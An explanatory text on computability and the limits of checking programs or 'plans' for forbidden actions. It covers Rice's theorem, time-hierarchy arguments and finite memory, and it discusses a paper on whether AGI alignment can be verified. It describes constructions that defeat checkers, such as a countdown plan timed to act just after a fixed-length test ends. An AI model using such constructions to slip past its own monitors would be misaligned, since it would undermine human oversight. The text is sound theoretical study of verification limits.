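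Each pass through Dolan's program runs every instruction and tries one rule from the Turing machine's table. If the rule doesn't apply, the simulated tape stays unchanged. The proof assumes unlimited memory and allows one instruction besides mov, an unconditional jump from the end of the program back to the start. The program halts by reading from an invalid address, and it doesn't modify its own code. In *The M/o/Vfuscator*, Domas (2015) turned the idea into a compiler that translates ordinary programs into mov instructions.

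The same trick could work on the office server. Suppose the administrator removes COMPARE, but COPY accepts a file name that a plan has read from another file. A plan can then compare two values using only COPY. It copies a 0 into the file named by the first value, then a 1 into the file named by the second. It then reads the file named by the first value, which contains a 1 only if the values match.

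**Magic: The Gathering** is a card game with more than 20,000 different cards. In *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete* (2019), Churchill, Biderman and Herrick built one of Rogozhin's universal machines, which has two states and 18 symbols, inside a two-player game. Creatures on the table represent the squares of the tape. A creature's type gives the symbol, its strength gives the distance from the scanned square, and its colour shows which side of that square it is on. One card weakens every creature so that only the one on the scanned square dies. Its death triggers another card, which writes the new symbol by creating a creature of the matching type. Other cards then adjust the creatures' strengths to move the tape.

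Once the machine starts, the rules force every move by both players. One player wins if the machine halts. Otherwise the game goes on forever, and the rules count it as a draw. No algorithm can therefore predict the outcome of every game of Magic, even when neither player has any choices left. An earlier version by Churchill worked only if players always chose to use certain optional effects, but the new one uses only compulsory effects. With a lucky draw, a player can set up the machine using a legal 60-card tournament deck, provided there is no limit on the number of creatures.

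Proofs of this kind can rely on very different assumptions about how the players behave. Dalaklis and Fields (2026), in *Riftbound is Turing Complete*, showed that a newer card game can run a universal machine in a single turn if the player follows a prescribed strategy and the opponent doesn't interfere. The strategy must also depend only on the state of the game. Without that condition, almost any game would have undecidable outcomes, since a player could do the computing outside the game by simulating a Turing machine and conceding if it halts.

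In all these systems, someone also has to prepare the starting configuration. Rule 110 simulates a chosen Turing machine only from a suitably prepared row, and a game of Magic acts as a computer only if it is specially set up. A designer worried about misuse therefore has to consider who controls the starting data as well as which primitives are available. But the lack of obvious computing instructions, as in a system that can only copy data, isn't evidence that the system can't compute.

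### The ingredients of universality

In all these systems, the next step depends on stored data, steps can repeat with no limit fixed in advance, and storage can grow without limit.

| System | Choice that depends on data | Repetition | Unlimited storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter machine | Jump if a register is 0 | Jumping back | Numbers of any size |
| SUBLEQ | Jump if the result is 0 or less | Jumping back | Endless memory cells |
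| Rule 110 | New value depends on neighbours | The rule applies at every step | Infinite row |
| mov | Reading a cell that may have changed | One jump at the end | Endless memory cells |
| Magic | A creature's type determines which card triggers | Forced turns | Any number of creatures |

A system that lacks one of the three is much easier to check. Without repetition, a plan ends after a limited number of steps. If storage is limited, the system must eventually return to an earlier state. Without choice, the plan follows the same sequence of instructions whatever the data. For example, a counter machine that could only increment and jump unconditionally would either stop or enter a fixed loop within as many steps as its program has instructions.

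Being able to choose, repeat and store a number of any size is still not enough for universal computation. A machine with one counter and a program of *k* instructions can do all three, but an algorithm can always determine whether it halts.

1. As long as the counter doesn't reach 0 at a test, the machine's next instruction depends only on its current one. Within *k* + 1 steps it must therefore return to an instruction it has already used, and from then on it repeats the same loop.
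2. If one trip round the loop leaves the counter the same or higher, the tests will never find 0 and the machine runs forever.
3. If each trip lowers the counter, a test will eventually find 0, and the algorithm can follow the machine to that point.
4. There are only *k* instructions at which the machine can find the counter at 0. If it finds 0 at the same instruction twice, it will repeat everything in between forever. Otherwise it must eventually stop or enter the endless loop of step 2.

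This argument fails if the machine has a second counter, because it can store a number there while it changes the first. A machine with one register is also universal if its instructions are powerful enough to multiply and divide by fixed numbers and test for a remainder, since it can then work directly on the packed number.

### LOOP programs

What happens if a language keeps choice and unlimited storage, but limits repetition? In *The complexity of loop programs*, Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie studied such a language in 1967. LOOP has five instructions:

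- X = Y copies register Y into register X.
- X = X + 1 adds 1 to register X.
- X = 0 sets register X to 0.
- LOOP X starts a block of instructions, which the program carries out as many times as the number in X.
- END closes the block.

The program fixes the number of repetitions when it reaches LOOP X, so later changes to X do not affect that number. The program "LOOP X, X = X + 1, END" therefore doubles X instead of running forever. LOOP can also express a choice when X is always 0 or 1, because the program then either skips the block or runs it once. Every LOOP program halts on every input, because each loop starts with a fixed number of repetitions.

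LOOP programs can compute addition, multiplication, powers, the *x*th prime number and nearly every other function used in practice. Meyer and Ritchie proved that they compute exactly the *primitive recursive functions*, a class that logicians had already defined in another way.

LOOP is not universal, however. If we number all the LOOP programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can define a function that takes a number *n*, runs program *n* on the input *n*, and adds 1 to the output. An algorithm can compute this function, since every LOOP program halts. But no LOOP program can, because if program *k* did, its output on the input *k* would have to be 1 more than itself. The same argument applies to any programming language in which every program halts, as long as an algorithm can list the programs and run them. Every such language therefore leaves out some computable functions, though they may be ones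 that nobody needs. The best-known function missing from LOOP, according to Wikipedia's *LOOP (programming language)*, is the Ackermann function, which grows too fast for any LOOP program to compute.

The text of a LOOP program also gives a limit on its running time, which depends on the program's length and on how deeply its loops are *nested*, or placed inside one another. Meyer and Ritchie defined a series of functions, one for each level of nesting. For a positive number *x*, the function for one level is 2*x*, and for two levels it is 2<sup>*x*</sup>. For three levels it is a tower of *x* twos, each the exponent of the one below, so the value for *x* = 4 is 65,536. A program with *k* instructions takes no longer than the function for its level, applied *k* times in a row to its largest input. These limits soon become too large to be useful in practice. Meyer and Ritchie remarked that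 a program that needed the seventh function might as well contain an infinite loop, since for inputs above 2 it wouldn't finish within the lifetime of the Milky Way.

The office administrator could likewise have the server allow REPEAT only when the number of repetitions is fixed before the loop begins, instead of refusing every plan that uses it. The newsletter plan would then be acceptable. Every plan would halt, so the administrator could check any of them by stepping through it from known starting files.

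The difficulty returns when the checker has to consider all possible inputs. Consider a plan that reads a number *N* from a file, runs the Goldbach search only as far as *N*, and leaks the payroll data if it finds a counterexample. It always halts, but it is harmless for every *N* only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. More generally, a LOOP program can simulate any Turing machine for *N* steps and perform the forbidden action if the machine halts within those steps. Some input triggers the action if and only if the Turing machine halts, so no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary LOOP program is harmless for every input.

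Other questions about what programs do on all inputs are also undecidable, even for programs with few levels of loops. *The Equivalence Problem of Simple Programs* (1970) proves that it is undecidable whether two programs with loops nested two deep always give the same results. Meyer and Ritchie proved that no algorithm can always determine whether a program with three or more levels of loops runs within the time limits for programs with one level fewer. Their proof also shows that there can be no perfect tool for removing instructions or levels of loops from LOOP programs without making them slower.

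Questions about a single known input remain decidable. For example, an algorithm can find out whether a LOOP program outputs 5 on input 0 by running it. This is a question about what the program does, so Rice's theorem does not hold for LOOP programs, as Matos (2016) notes in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*. Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, worked out exactly which properties of primitive recursive functions an algorithm can decide from their definitions.

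## Rice's theorem and why reading a plan cannot settle what it does (from 1951)

In a universal language, almost every question about what programs do is undecidable. Henry Gordon Rice proved this in a doctoral dissertation at Syracuse University in 1951 and published the result in 1953.

### The theorem

Rice's theorem concerns programs that take a whole number as input and either output a number or run forever. A program's *behaviour* is the complete list of its results, showing for each input either the output or that there is none. A *behavioural property* depends only on this list, so two programs with the same behaviour either both have the property or both lack it. Outputting the square of the input is a behavioural property, but containing a multiplication instruction is not, because one squaring program may multiply while another adds repeatedly.

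A property is *trivial* if every program has it or none does. For example, no program both halts on input 0 and runs forever on input 0. Rice's theorem covers every other behavioural property:

**If a behavioural property is non-trivial, no algorithm can decide, for every program in a universal language, whether the program has it.**

All of these questions are therefore undecidable:

- Does the program halt on input 0?
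- Does it halt on every input?
- Does it ever output 0?
- Does it give the same output for every input?
- Does it behave exactly like some other given program?

The last question matters to anyone who reviews plans. The office administrator might want to save work by approving any plan that does the same thing as one from last month. This is easy to check if the two texts are identical, but no algorithm can always tell whether a plan written differently does the same thing.

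### The proof

The proof shows that an algorithm for any such property would also solve the halting problem.

1. Suppose an algorithm C decides some non-trivial behavioural property. Consider a program that runs forever on every input, and assume that it lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead, which C also decides if we swap yes and no.)
2. The property is non-trivial, so some program *b* has it.
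3. Given any program *p* and input *x*, write a new program *t*. On input *n*, *t* first simulates *p* on *x*. If the simulation halts, *t* then runs *b* on *n* and outputs the result.
4. If *p* halts on *x*, then *t* behaves exactly like *b* and has the property. If *p* does not halt on *x*, then *t* runs forever on every input and lacks the property.
5. Running C on the text of *t* would therefore reveal whether *p* halts on *x*. No algorithm can do that for every *p* and *x*, so C does not exist.

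Suppose, for example, that C recognises programs that compute squares. Then *t* is the program "simulate *p* on *x*, then output *n*<sup>2</sup>", which computes squares exactly when *p* halts on *x*. Writing *t* only requires joining two existing programs, and nobody has to run it.

A second proof uses Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, which shows that a program can obtain its own text and compute with it. Given one program that has the property and one that lacks it, we can write a third that runs C on its own text. If C outputs yes, the third program behaves like the one that lacks the property, and if C outputs no, it behaves like the one that has it, so C is wrong in both cases.

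### Questions about the text

Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text. An algorithm can always determine whether a plan contains SEND, how long it is, or how many loops it has. These properties aren't behavioural. For example, adding an unreachable SEND to a plan that had none changes whether the plan contains SEND but not what it does.

Some decidable questions involve running the program. We can find out whether a program halts within five steps by running it for five steps. Halting within five steps isn't a behavioural property either, because two programs with the same outputs may take different numbers of steps.

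A fact about a plan's text can still show that the plan is harmless. If data can leave the office only through SEND, a plan without SEND can't leak anything. But many plans that contain SEND are harmless too. A text test that matched a non-trivial behavioural property exactly would decide that property, and Rice's theorem rules this out.

### From programs to plans

If a set of primitives is universal, its plans are programs. But the definition of behaviour above includes only final outputs, and a plan can take a forbidden action along the way. For example, two office plans might both output "done" at the end, even though one of them emailed the payroll file to a stranger.

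Pérez-Acle therefore defines a plan's visible behaviour as the sequence of outside actions it performs on each input, followed by its final answer if it gives one. Internal steps and timing don't count. Rice's argument carries over as long as a plan can simulate another program without letting that program's actions take effect. Suppose some plans follow a rule about visible behaviour and others break it. The *silent plan*, which runs forever without doing anything visible, either follows the rule or breaks it. If *q* is any plan that does the opposite, then the plan "simulate machine M on input *w*, then behave like *q*" agrees with the silent plan on the rule exactly when M never halts on *w*.

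In the simplest case, *q* performs the forbidden action. The plan is then the simulate-then-act plan used to reduce the halting problem to plan checking, and it is harmless exactly when M never halts on *w*. Pérez-Acle credits the construction to Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, who published it in 2021.

In some cases the answer is obvious. Suppose M is a counter machine that starts with 3 in its only register and repeats a loop until the register contains 0. If each pass through the loop subtracts 1, M halts after three passes and the plan is harmful. If each pass adds 1 instead, M never halts and the plan is harmless, though the two plans differ by only one instruction. But M can be any machine, and no single method works for all of them.

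The difficulty remains even if the checker has the full text of the plan, an exact statement of the rule and as much time as it needs.

### Confirming harm and confirming harmlessness

Suppose a plan leaks the payroll file at step 5,000. The number 5,000 is a *certificate* of harm, because anyone can check it by running the plan for that many steps on a simulated server. A set of plans is confirmable exactly when there is a system of certificates in which every member has a finite certificate, no non-member has one, and an algorithm can check any proposed certificate in finite time. If such a system exists, a procedure can confirm a member by trying all possible certificates in turn. Conversely, if a procedure confirms the members, the number of steps it takes to confirm each one can be its certificate.

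No system of certificates covers all harmless plans and no harmful ones, since it would confirm every case of non-halting.

For any sound system of certificates, Pérez-Acle shows how to write a harmless plan that the system cannot certify. The plan searches through every possible certificate and leaks the payroll file if it finds one that certifies the plan itself as harmless. A sound system can't contain such a certificate, because the plan would then leak the file. The search therefore never ends, and the plan is harmless but has no certificate. The plan is longer than the certificate checker by a roughly constant amount. Pérez-Acle built such plans for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and each plan was 938 to 949 characters longer than its checker.

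Any sound procedure must miss infinitely many harmless plans, so adding the missing plan to an approved list doesn't solve the problem. If the procedure missed only finitely many, someone could add them all to the list, and it would then confirm every harmless plan, which is impossible.

For some other kinds of rule, even violations are not confirmable. Pérez-Acle compares three.

| Rule | Are violations confirmable? | Is compliance confirmable? |
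|---|---|---|
| Safety: never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: publish the same report whether a secret bit is 0 or 1 | No | No |
| Response: eventually answer every request | No | No |

Violations of confidentiality are not confirmable because a plan can break the rule exactly when M never halts on *w*. Such a plan publishes "0" at once if the secret bit is 0. If the bit is 1, it first simulates M on *w* and publishes "0" only if M halts. If M halts, both reports read "0" and the plan complies, since this version of the rule ignores timing. If M never halts, the report for bit 1 stays empty and the plan breaks the rule, so confirming the violation would confirm that M never halts. Violations of response are not confirmable either, because a plan can simulate M whenever a request arrives and reply only if M halts. Requests then go unanswered forever exactly when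 M never halts.

Confidentiality and response are harder to decide than safety. A hypothetical device that solved the halting problem for ordinary programs would let us decide whether any given plan ever performs the forbidden action, but not always whether a plan keeps the secret or answers every request.

### The Goldbach plan

The plan based on Goldbach's conjecture is a simulate-then-act plan in which M searches for a counterexample. If M finds one, the plan performs the forbidden action. Pérez-Acle ran it with limits from 10 steps to a million, and the longest run checked every even number up to 2,000,004. The forbidden action did not occur in any run. In the same test, a plan based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million performed the forbidden action at step 1,001.

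Goldbach's conjecture was still open in early December 2026. *A Goldbach-Type Problem for the Unitary Möbius Function* (November 2026) describes it as unresolved.

A weaker version of the conjecture replaces primes with numbers that have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats, so 8 (2 × 2 × 2) and 12 (2 × 2 × 3) qualify as well as the primes. According to *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破！*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two such numbers, and the proof passed a check in Lean. If the report is right, a plan that performs the forbidden action only on finding an exception to this weaker statement is known to be harmless. The original Goldbach plan differs only in testing for primes, and nobody knows whether it is harmless.

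Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled such cases too. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that the proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Any plan that performs the forbidden action only if it finds a counterexample to either hypothesis is therefore harmless.

A proof about a plan is useful only if it proves the right statement. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean. It replaced the requirement that two primes add up to the target with a requirement that their sum minus the target equal 0, using a subtraction that gives 0 whenever the true result would be negative. The primes 3 and 3 then pass for every even number from 6 upward, since 6 minus 20, for example, counts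 as 0. All six proof-checkers in the test correctly accepted the proof, which was valid but did not prove Goldbach's conjecture.

Pérez-Acle suggests the Collatz conjecture as another example, but it does not translate into a plan as directly. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. A counterexample could enter a loop that never reaches 1, which a plan can detect, or its sequence could grow forever. Following a sequence that grows forever would never show that it fails to reach 1. A plan that checked each starting number this way could follow such a sequence forever and never perform the forbidden action. It would then be harmless even though the conjecture was false.

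### What a finite record can settle

The *Rice–Shapiro theorem*, named after Rice and Norman Shapiro, shows that a program has a confirmable behavioural property exactly when some finite part of the program's list of results guarantees that property. "Outputs 0 on input 7" meets this condition because one result guarantees it. "Halts on every input" does not, because any finite list of results leaves infinitely many inputs unchecked. "Halts on only finitely many inputs" also fails, because the program might halt on more inputs than the list shows.

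Pérez-Acle proves a version for visible behaviour. Here a *finite record* is a list of the first few actions that a plan performs on each of finitely many inputs. A set of plans is confirmable exactly when an algorithm can list a collection of finite records such that a plan belongs to the set if and only if its behaviour matches one of them. Matching plans may go on to do more than the record shows. It follows that a confirmable set must meet two conditions:

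- **Extra actions never remove a plan from the set.** If a plan belongs, so does any plan that does the same things and then more.
- **A finite part of a plan's behaviour is enough.** If a plan belongs, so does some plan that performs only a finite part of its actions.

Both proofs use a plan whose membership depends on whether M halts on *w*. For the first condition, suppose that *p* belongs to the set but *q*, which does everything *p* does and then more, does not. We can then write a plan that behaves like *p* while simulating M in the background, and switches to behaving like *q* if M halts. The plan can switch at any point because *q* starts with the same actions as *p*, so whatever the plan has already done also fits *q*. The plan belongs to the set exactly when M never halts on *w*, so a procedure that confirmed membership would also confirm non-halting.

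For the second condition, suppose that *p* belongs to the set but that no plan performing only a finite part of its behaviour does. We can build a plan that, on input *n*, first simulates M for *n* steps. If M has not halted by then, the plan does what *p* does on *n*. Otherwise it does nothing. If M never halts, the plan behaves like *p* on every input, so it belongs to the set. If M halts, the plan copies *p* on only finitely many inputs, so it performs only a finite part of *p*'s behaviour and does not belong. Confirming membership would again confirm that M never halts.

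The set of plans that leak meets both conditions, because a leak appears in a finite record and nothing the plan does later can undo it. The set of plans that never leak fails the first condition, because the silent plan belongs to it but a plan that does more may leak. The set of plans that answer every request fails the second, because a finite record covers only finitely many requests.

This criterion can help people write rules. "Write to the log before doing anything else" is a confirmable requirement, because a plan's first visible action on a known input shows whether it complied. "Never send a file without first writing to the log" is not confirmable, because a plan that has sent nothing so far may still send a file without logging it. Pérez-Acle recommends confirmable requirements where certification matters, but they guarantee less, since a plan could write to the log and then leak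 the payroll file in the next step.

Some of these questions remain undecidable even when every plan is known to halt. Georg Kreisel, Daniel Lacombe and Joseph Shoenfield, and independently Grigori Tseitin, studied programs that halt on every input. They proved that if an algorithm can decide a behavioural property for all such programs, then for each program, a finite number of its outputs is enough to settle the answer. So no algorithm can decide whether every output of such a program is even.

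### When the theorem applies

Rice's theorem rules out a perfect checker for plans only under certain conditions.

- **The primitives are universal, with no limit on memory or running time.** If there is a fixed limit on either, an algorithm can answer the plan-checking question for a known input, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time.
- **The rule concerns visible behaviour.** It must also be non-trivial, so at least one plan complies and at least one does not. Whether real harm is a property of this kind is a separate question.
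- **The checker is an algorithm.** The theorem does not prevent anyone from defining the harmless plans exactly. "Never performs the forbidden action" does so in five words, but it doesn't provide a way to check them.
- **The checker must finish with the right answer for every plan.** A checker that may refuse harmless plans, or leave some plans undecided, can still be sound.

Letting the checker use random numbers does not help. Suppose a checker flips coins and, for every plan, gives the right answer with a probability of at least two thirds. Pérez-Acle shows that an ordinary algorithm could then decide the question with certainty. It would simulate the checker on every possible sequence of coin flips, for longer and longer runs, add up the probability of each answer, and output the first answer to pass one half. This answer must be right, because the right answer's total eventually passes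 one half and the wrong answer's never rises above one third.

### Common misreadings

Rice's theorem, like the halting theorem, rules out only a single method for verifying all programs, so some programs can still be verified. For any one plan, either "output yes" or "output no" is an algorithm that gives the right answer, although it may be hard to find out which. For all plans up to a given length, there is a finite table of correct answers. The theorem implies only that no algorithm can produce the right table for every length.

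Some filters are still useful, and it is another misreading of the theorem to think otherwise. If people need only plans in one simple, recognisable form, a filter can refuse all others without blocking any plan they need.

The theorem also does not show that typical plans are hard to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions for a small counter machine. Only 1.6% performed the forbidden action, and most of those did so within the first few steps. For programs with 24 instructions, an eight-step test run missed 30.2% of the harmful ones, a 16-step run missed 2.9%, and a 32-step run missed 0.2%. A 128-step run missed no harmful programs of any length.

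Random programs are a poor guide to what someone would write to get past a checker. One of Pérez-Acle's designed programs counts down from a number *d* and then performs the forbidden action at step 2*d* + 3. Setting *d* to 2,047 is enough to get past a test of 4,096 steps, because the action then happens at step 4,097.

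## What changes when memory and time are limited (from 1965)

Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. As critics of undecidability arguments often point out, every question about what a real computer will do from a known starting point is therefore decidable, but the checking can take far longer than anyone could wait.

### Why finite memory makes every question decidable

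Suppose a machine has *m* bits of state, counting both its memory and its current position in the program. It has 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible configurations, so if no new data arrives during the run, it must repeat one within 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps and start to loop. A machine with 3 bits, for example, has eight configurations, but a run of eight steps passes through nine, counting the first, so at least one must repeat. A machine that has not performed the forbidden action within 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps therefore never will.

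A checker can therefore run the plan for 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps and then give the right answer. It can use a counter of about *m* bits to stop at the right step, so it doesn't need to store the configurations it has seen. The problem is how long this takes, shown here for a checker that runs a billion steps per second.

| Bits of state | Configurations | Time to run 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps |
|---|---|---|
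| 20 | about a million | 1 millisecond |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 18 minutes |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 585 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 40 trillion years |
| 16,384 | about 10<sup>4,932</sup> | about 4 × 10<sup>4,915</sup> years |

The last row is for the memory of one of Mazonka and Kolodin's small SUBLEQ processors. For a gigabyte of memory, the number of configurations has about 2.4 billion digits. Many runs stop or repeat long before the limit, but a plan that uses its memory to count upward can go through nearly all the configurations.

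Exact checking is practical for tiny machines. Pérez-Acle classified all 2,744 three-state machines in a simple model and found that 894 perform the forbidden action and 1,850 never do. A cruder filter, which rejects any machine whose description contains the forbidden action, accepted 71.9% of the harmless three-state machines but only 47.3% of the harmless five-state ones.

### The time-hierarchy theorem

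A checker can sometimes find out what a plan does without running it. If a plan counts to a trillion and then stops, anyone who reads it can see that it never sends a file. Could a good enough checker always find such a shortcut?

In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the *time-hierarchy theorem* in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*. It shows that with substantially more time, computers can answer questions that no algorithm can answer in less time. For example, an algorithm can answer some questions about inputs of length *n* in about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, but no algorithm can answer them in *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, *n*<sup>100</sup> steps or any other fixed power of *n*. The proof resembles the one for the halting problem, except that it limits how many steps each program can run.

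Pérez-Acle adapts the proof to plan checking. Suppose the office server stops every plan after *T* steps, and the administrator wants to know in advance whether a plan will perform the forbidden action by then.

1. Suppose a checker D takes the text of any plan and the number *T*, and always outputs correctly whether the plan performs the forbidden action within *T* steps.
2. Write a plan *d* that runs D on *d*'s own text and *T*, without any visible action. If D outputs "harmless", *d* performs the forbidden action. If D outputs "harmful", *d* stops.
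3. If D finishes early enough for *d* to act within *T* steps, D is wrong in both cases.
4. D is always right, so it must finish too late for that. On an ordinary computer, running D inside *d* takes at most a constant factor longer than running D alone. So D must take at least a fixed fraction of *T* steps on this plan.

The halting proof shows that D does not exist. With a time limit of *T* steps, D does exist, because it can run any plan for that long. When D runs *d*, *d* spends its whole time limit running D. D then outputs "harmless", which is correct because *d* has done nothing forbidden in its first *T* steps. But *d* would perform the forbidden action soon afterwards, so the office can rely on D's answer only if the server actually stops plans at the limit.

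Pérez-Acle wrote a plan of this kind for each of eight checkers and tested them with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Five of them behave as follows when the limit is 1,024.

| Checker | Output for its own plan | What the plan does within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Run the plan for 1,024 steps | Harmless | Nothing forbidden |
| Run the plan for 512 steps | Harmless | Performs the forbidden action at step 515 |
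| Search the text for the forbidden action | Harmful | Stops without performing it |
| Always output "harmless" | Harmless | Performs the forbidden action |
| Always output "harmful" | Harmful | Stops without performing it |

The first checker was right at every limit, and the others were always wrong. Of the three not shown, one ran the plan for √*T* steps, one judged it by its length, and one flipped a coin.

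Each of these plans took only a few hundred characters, whatever the limit, because *T* appears in the text only as a number. Adding a zero to *T* lengthens the text by one character but multiplies the checker's work by about ten. A checker that is faster than this on every plan must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer. In the worst case, then, a perfect check in advance takes not much less computation than running the plan in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden action.

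It is unclear whether someone who submits a plan could save the administrator this work by attaching a certificate. A certificate of harm could name the step at which the plan leaks, but checking it means running the plan up to that step. Pérez-Acle notes that the time-limited question is as hard as any that algorithms can answer in exponential time. If every harmful plan had a short certificate that was quick to check, then so would every yes answer to those questions, and nobody knows whether that is true.

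### Limits on a checker's memory

A version of the argument also applies to memory, with no limit on time. The plan *d* needs only as much memory as D uses, plus a fixed amount. So if D uses a gigabyte to check *d*, it is wrong about a plan that needs only slightly more than a gigabyte. A checker that is right about every plan that runs within a given amount of memory must use roughly that much itself.

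Pérez-Acle also sets *T* to 2<sup>*m*</sup> and concludes that a checker can need about 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps to check a plan of roughly *m* bits. This holds when the plan's text is that long and its time limit is 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps. It doesn't prove that plans with only *m* bits of *memory* are that hard to check, because *d* has to run the checker, which may need much more memory.

Whether such plans are hard to check depends on whether two classes of questions, *P* and *PSPACE*, are different. An algorithm can answer any question in P in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE limits memory in the same way but doesn't limit time. Checking short plans with *m* bits of memory is among the hardest questions in PSPACE, as are many planning problems. If P and PSPACE are different, no checker for these plans can always finish in a number of steps no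 greater than some fixed power of *m*. Most researchers expect that the classes are different, but nobody has proved it.

### Random plans and hostile plans

The time-hierarchy argument proves that each fast checker fails on at least one plan, but it doesn't show how often a checker would be given such a plan. Pérez-Acle's random programs give some idea, since few were unsafe and a 128-step test found all the unsafe ones. The eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs of length 24 but none of those of length 4.

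At every length, half of the unsafe programs had performed the forbidden action within six steps. The number of steps it took for 99% to do so rose from 3 at length 4 to 21 at length 24. A few programs with loops took longer, and the slowest took 123 steps. Pérez-Acle also ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a smaller version of the language, and every unsafe one performed the forbidden action within six steps.

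So a short test may work well for an administrator who reviews plans from careless colleagues, although a test of any fixed length will miss more as programs get longer. It is likely to fail against a thief, who can write a plan like Pérez-Acle's countdown program. Even for careless colleagues, the percentages are only a rough guide, because they come from random sequences of instructions, whereas people write loops on purpose and useful plans often run for millions of steps.

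The confidentiality test compared a program's reports for the two values of the secret bit after a fixed number of steps. Raising the step limit did not remove all the errors. At every limit of 64 steps or more, the test rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length. At 4,096 steps, it wrongly rejected 5,434 programs. All of them published the same endless sequence for both values of the bit, but at different speeds, so one report was longer than the other when the test stopped.

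### Certifying every size at once

The finite-machine argument works for one size of machine at a time. Suppose a manufacturer sells the office server in every storage size and wants to certify that a plan is harmless on all of them. The plan simulates a Turing machine M in scratch files, stops if it runs out of space, and leaks the payroll data if M halts. On any one server, an algorithm can decide whether the plan leaks the data. But if M halts, it uses a finite amount of tape, so the plan leaks the data on every server with enough storage. The plan is harmless at every size exactly when M never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every M.

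Boris Trakhtenbrot proved a general result of this kind in 1950. He showed that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of *first-order logic*, whether it is true in all finite structures. These sentences describe objects and the relations between them, using words such as "and", "not", "for every object" and "there is an object". The proof again uses the halting problem.

1. Given a Turing machine M, arrange a finite set of objects in order and use them to number both the moments of a run and the squares of the tape.
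2. Write a sentence with relations that record M's state, the scanned square and the contents of the tape at each moment. The sentence requires that M starts correctly, that each moment follows from the previous one by M's table, and that M halts at some moment.
3. If M halts, any finite structure that records the whole run makes the sentence true. If M never halts, no finite structure can, because none contains a moment at which M halts.
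4. The negation of the sentence is therefore true in all finite structures exactly when M never halts.

If a first-order sentence is false in some finite structure, checking structures with one object, then two, and so on will eventually find such a structure. But no procedure can confirm every sentence that is true in all finite structures. When infinite structures are included, a procedure can confirm every sentence that is true in all structures, because each such sentence has a finite proof.

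Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses the theorem to answer the finite-machine objection. The paper responds to a proposal by Melo and colleagues to restrict AI systems to finite machines that always halt, which would make their safety decidable. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can settle the question for any one fixed structure. But a system that modifies itself may move to a different configuration, so Gumbau Mezquita argues that a useful certificate must cover all finite configurations, and that no algorithm can decide whether such a certificate is justified.

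The mathematics is right, but the conclusion assumes that size has no upper limit. If the operator of a system can guarantee that it will never have more than a terabyte of memory, the system has finitely many configurations, so the problem is decidable, though exhaustive search would be hopelessly slow. The theorem also does not rule out proofs about particular systems. If every primitive on the office server keeps payroll data inside the building regardless of file size, one short proof covers all sizes.

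Gumbau Mezquita also claims that in fixed environments, if P and PSPACE are different, some safety requirements take at least exponential time to check. This doesn't follow, because the assumption rules out running times such as *n*<sup>3</sup> or *n*<sup>100</sup> for the hardest questions in PSPACE, but not 2<sup>√*n*</sup>, which eventually outgrows every fixed power of *n* but grows more slowly than 2<sup>*cn*</sup> for any positive constant *c*. To prove that a problem takes exponential time, researchers usually relied on a stronger assumption, which turned out in October 2026 to be false.

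### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The assumption concerned *3-SAT*, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three variables or their negations to be true. An exhaustive search of *n* variables tries 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* above 0. A strong version, SETH, states that no algorithm can cut the exponent *n* by a fixed percentage that holds however many variables each condition may contain.

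OpenAI announced a refutation of both in late October 2026. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the running time as 2 to a power proportional to *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), multiplied by a fixed power of the size of the formula. That exponent grows only slightly more slowly than *n*. If the constant of proportionality were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent would not fall to half of *n* until *n* reached 2<sup>256</sup>, or about 10<sup>77</sup>. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an independent refutation, found by an internal Claude model. Both companies' results have Lean proofs. A month later, John D. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation.

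Many results about how long it takes to check programs assume one of these hypotheses. *On the Complexity of Bounded Context Switching* (2016) studies programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory, when control passes between the parts at most *k* times. It gives lower bounds ranging from about 2<sup>*k*</sup> to *k*<sup>*k*</sup> steps for different versions of the problem. For *k* = 10, these are about a thousand and ten billion steps. The paper assumes ETH because nobody knew how to separate the two growth rates without an assumption. *Fine-Grained Complexity of Safety Verification* (2018) describes its algorithms for two problems about such programs as the first that "can be proven optimal". The proofs rely on ETH, SETH and a related assumption.

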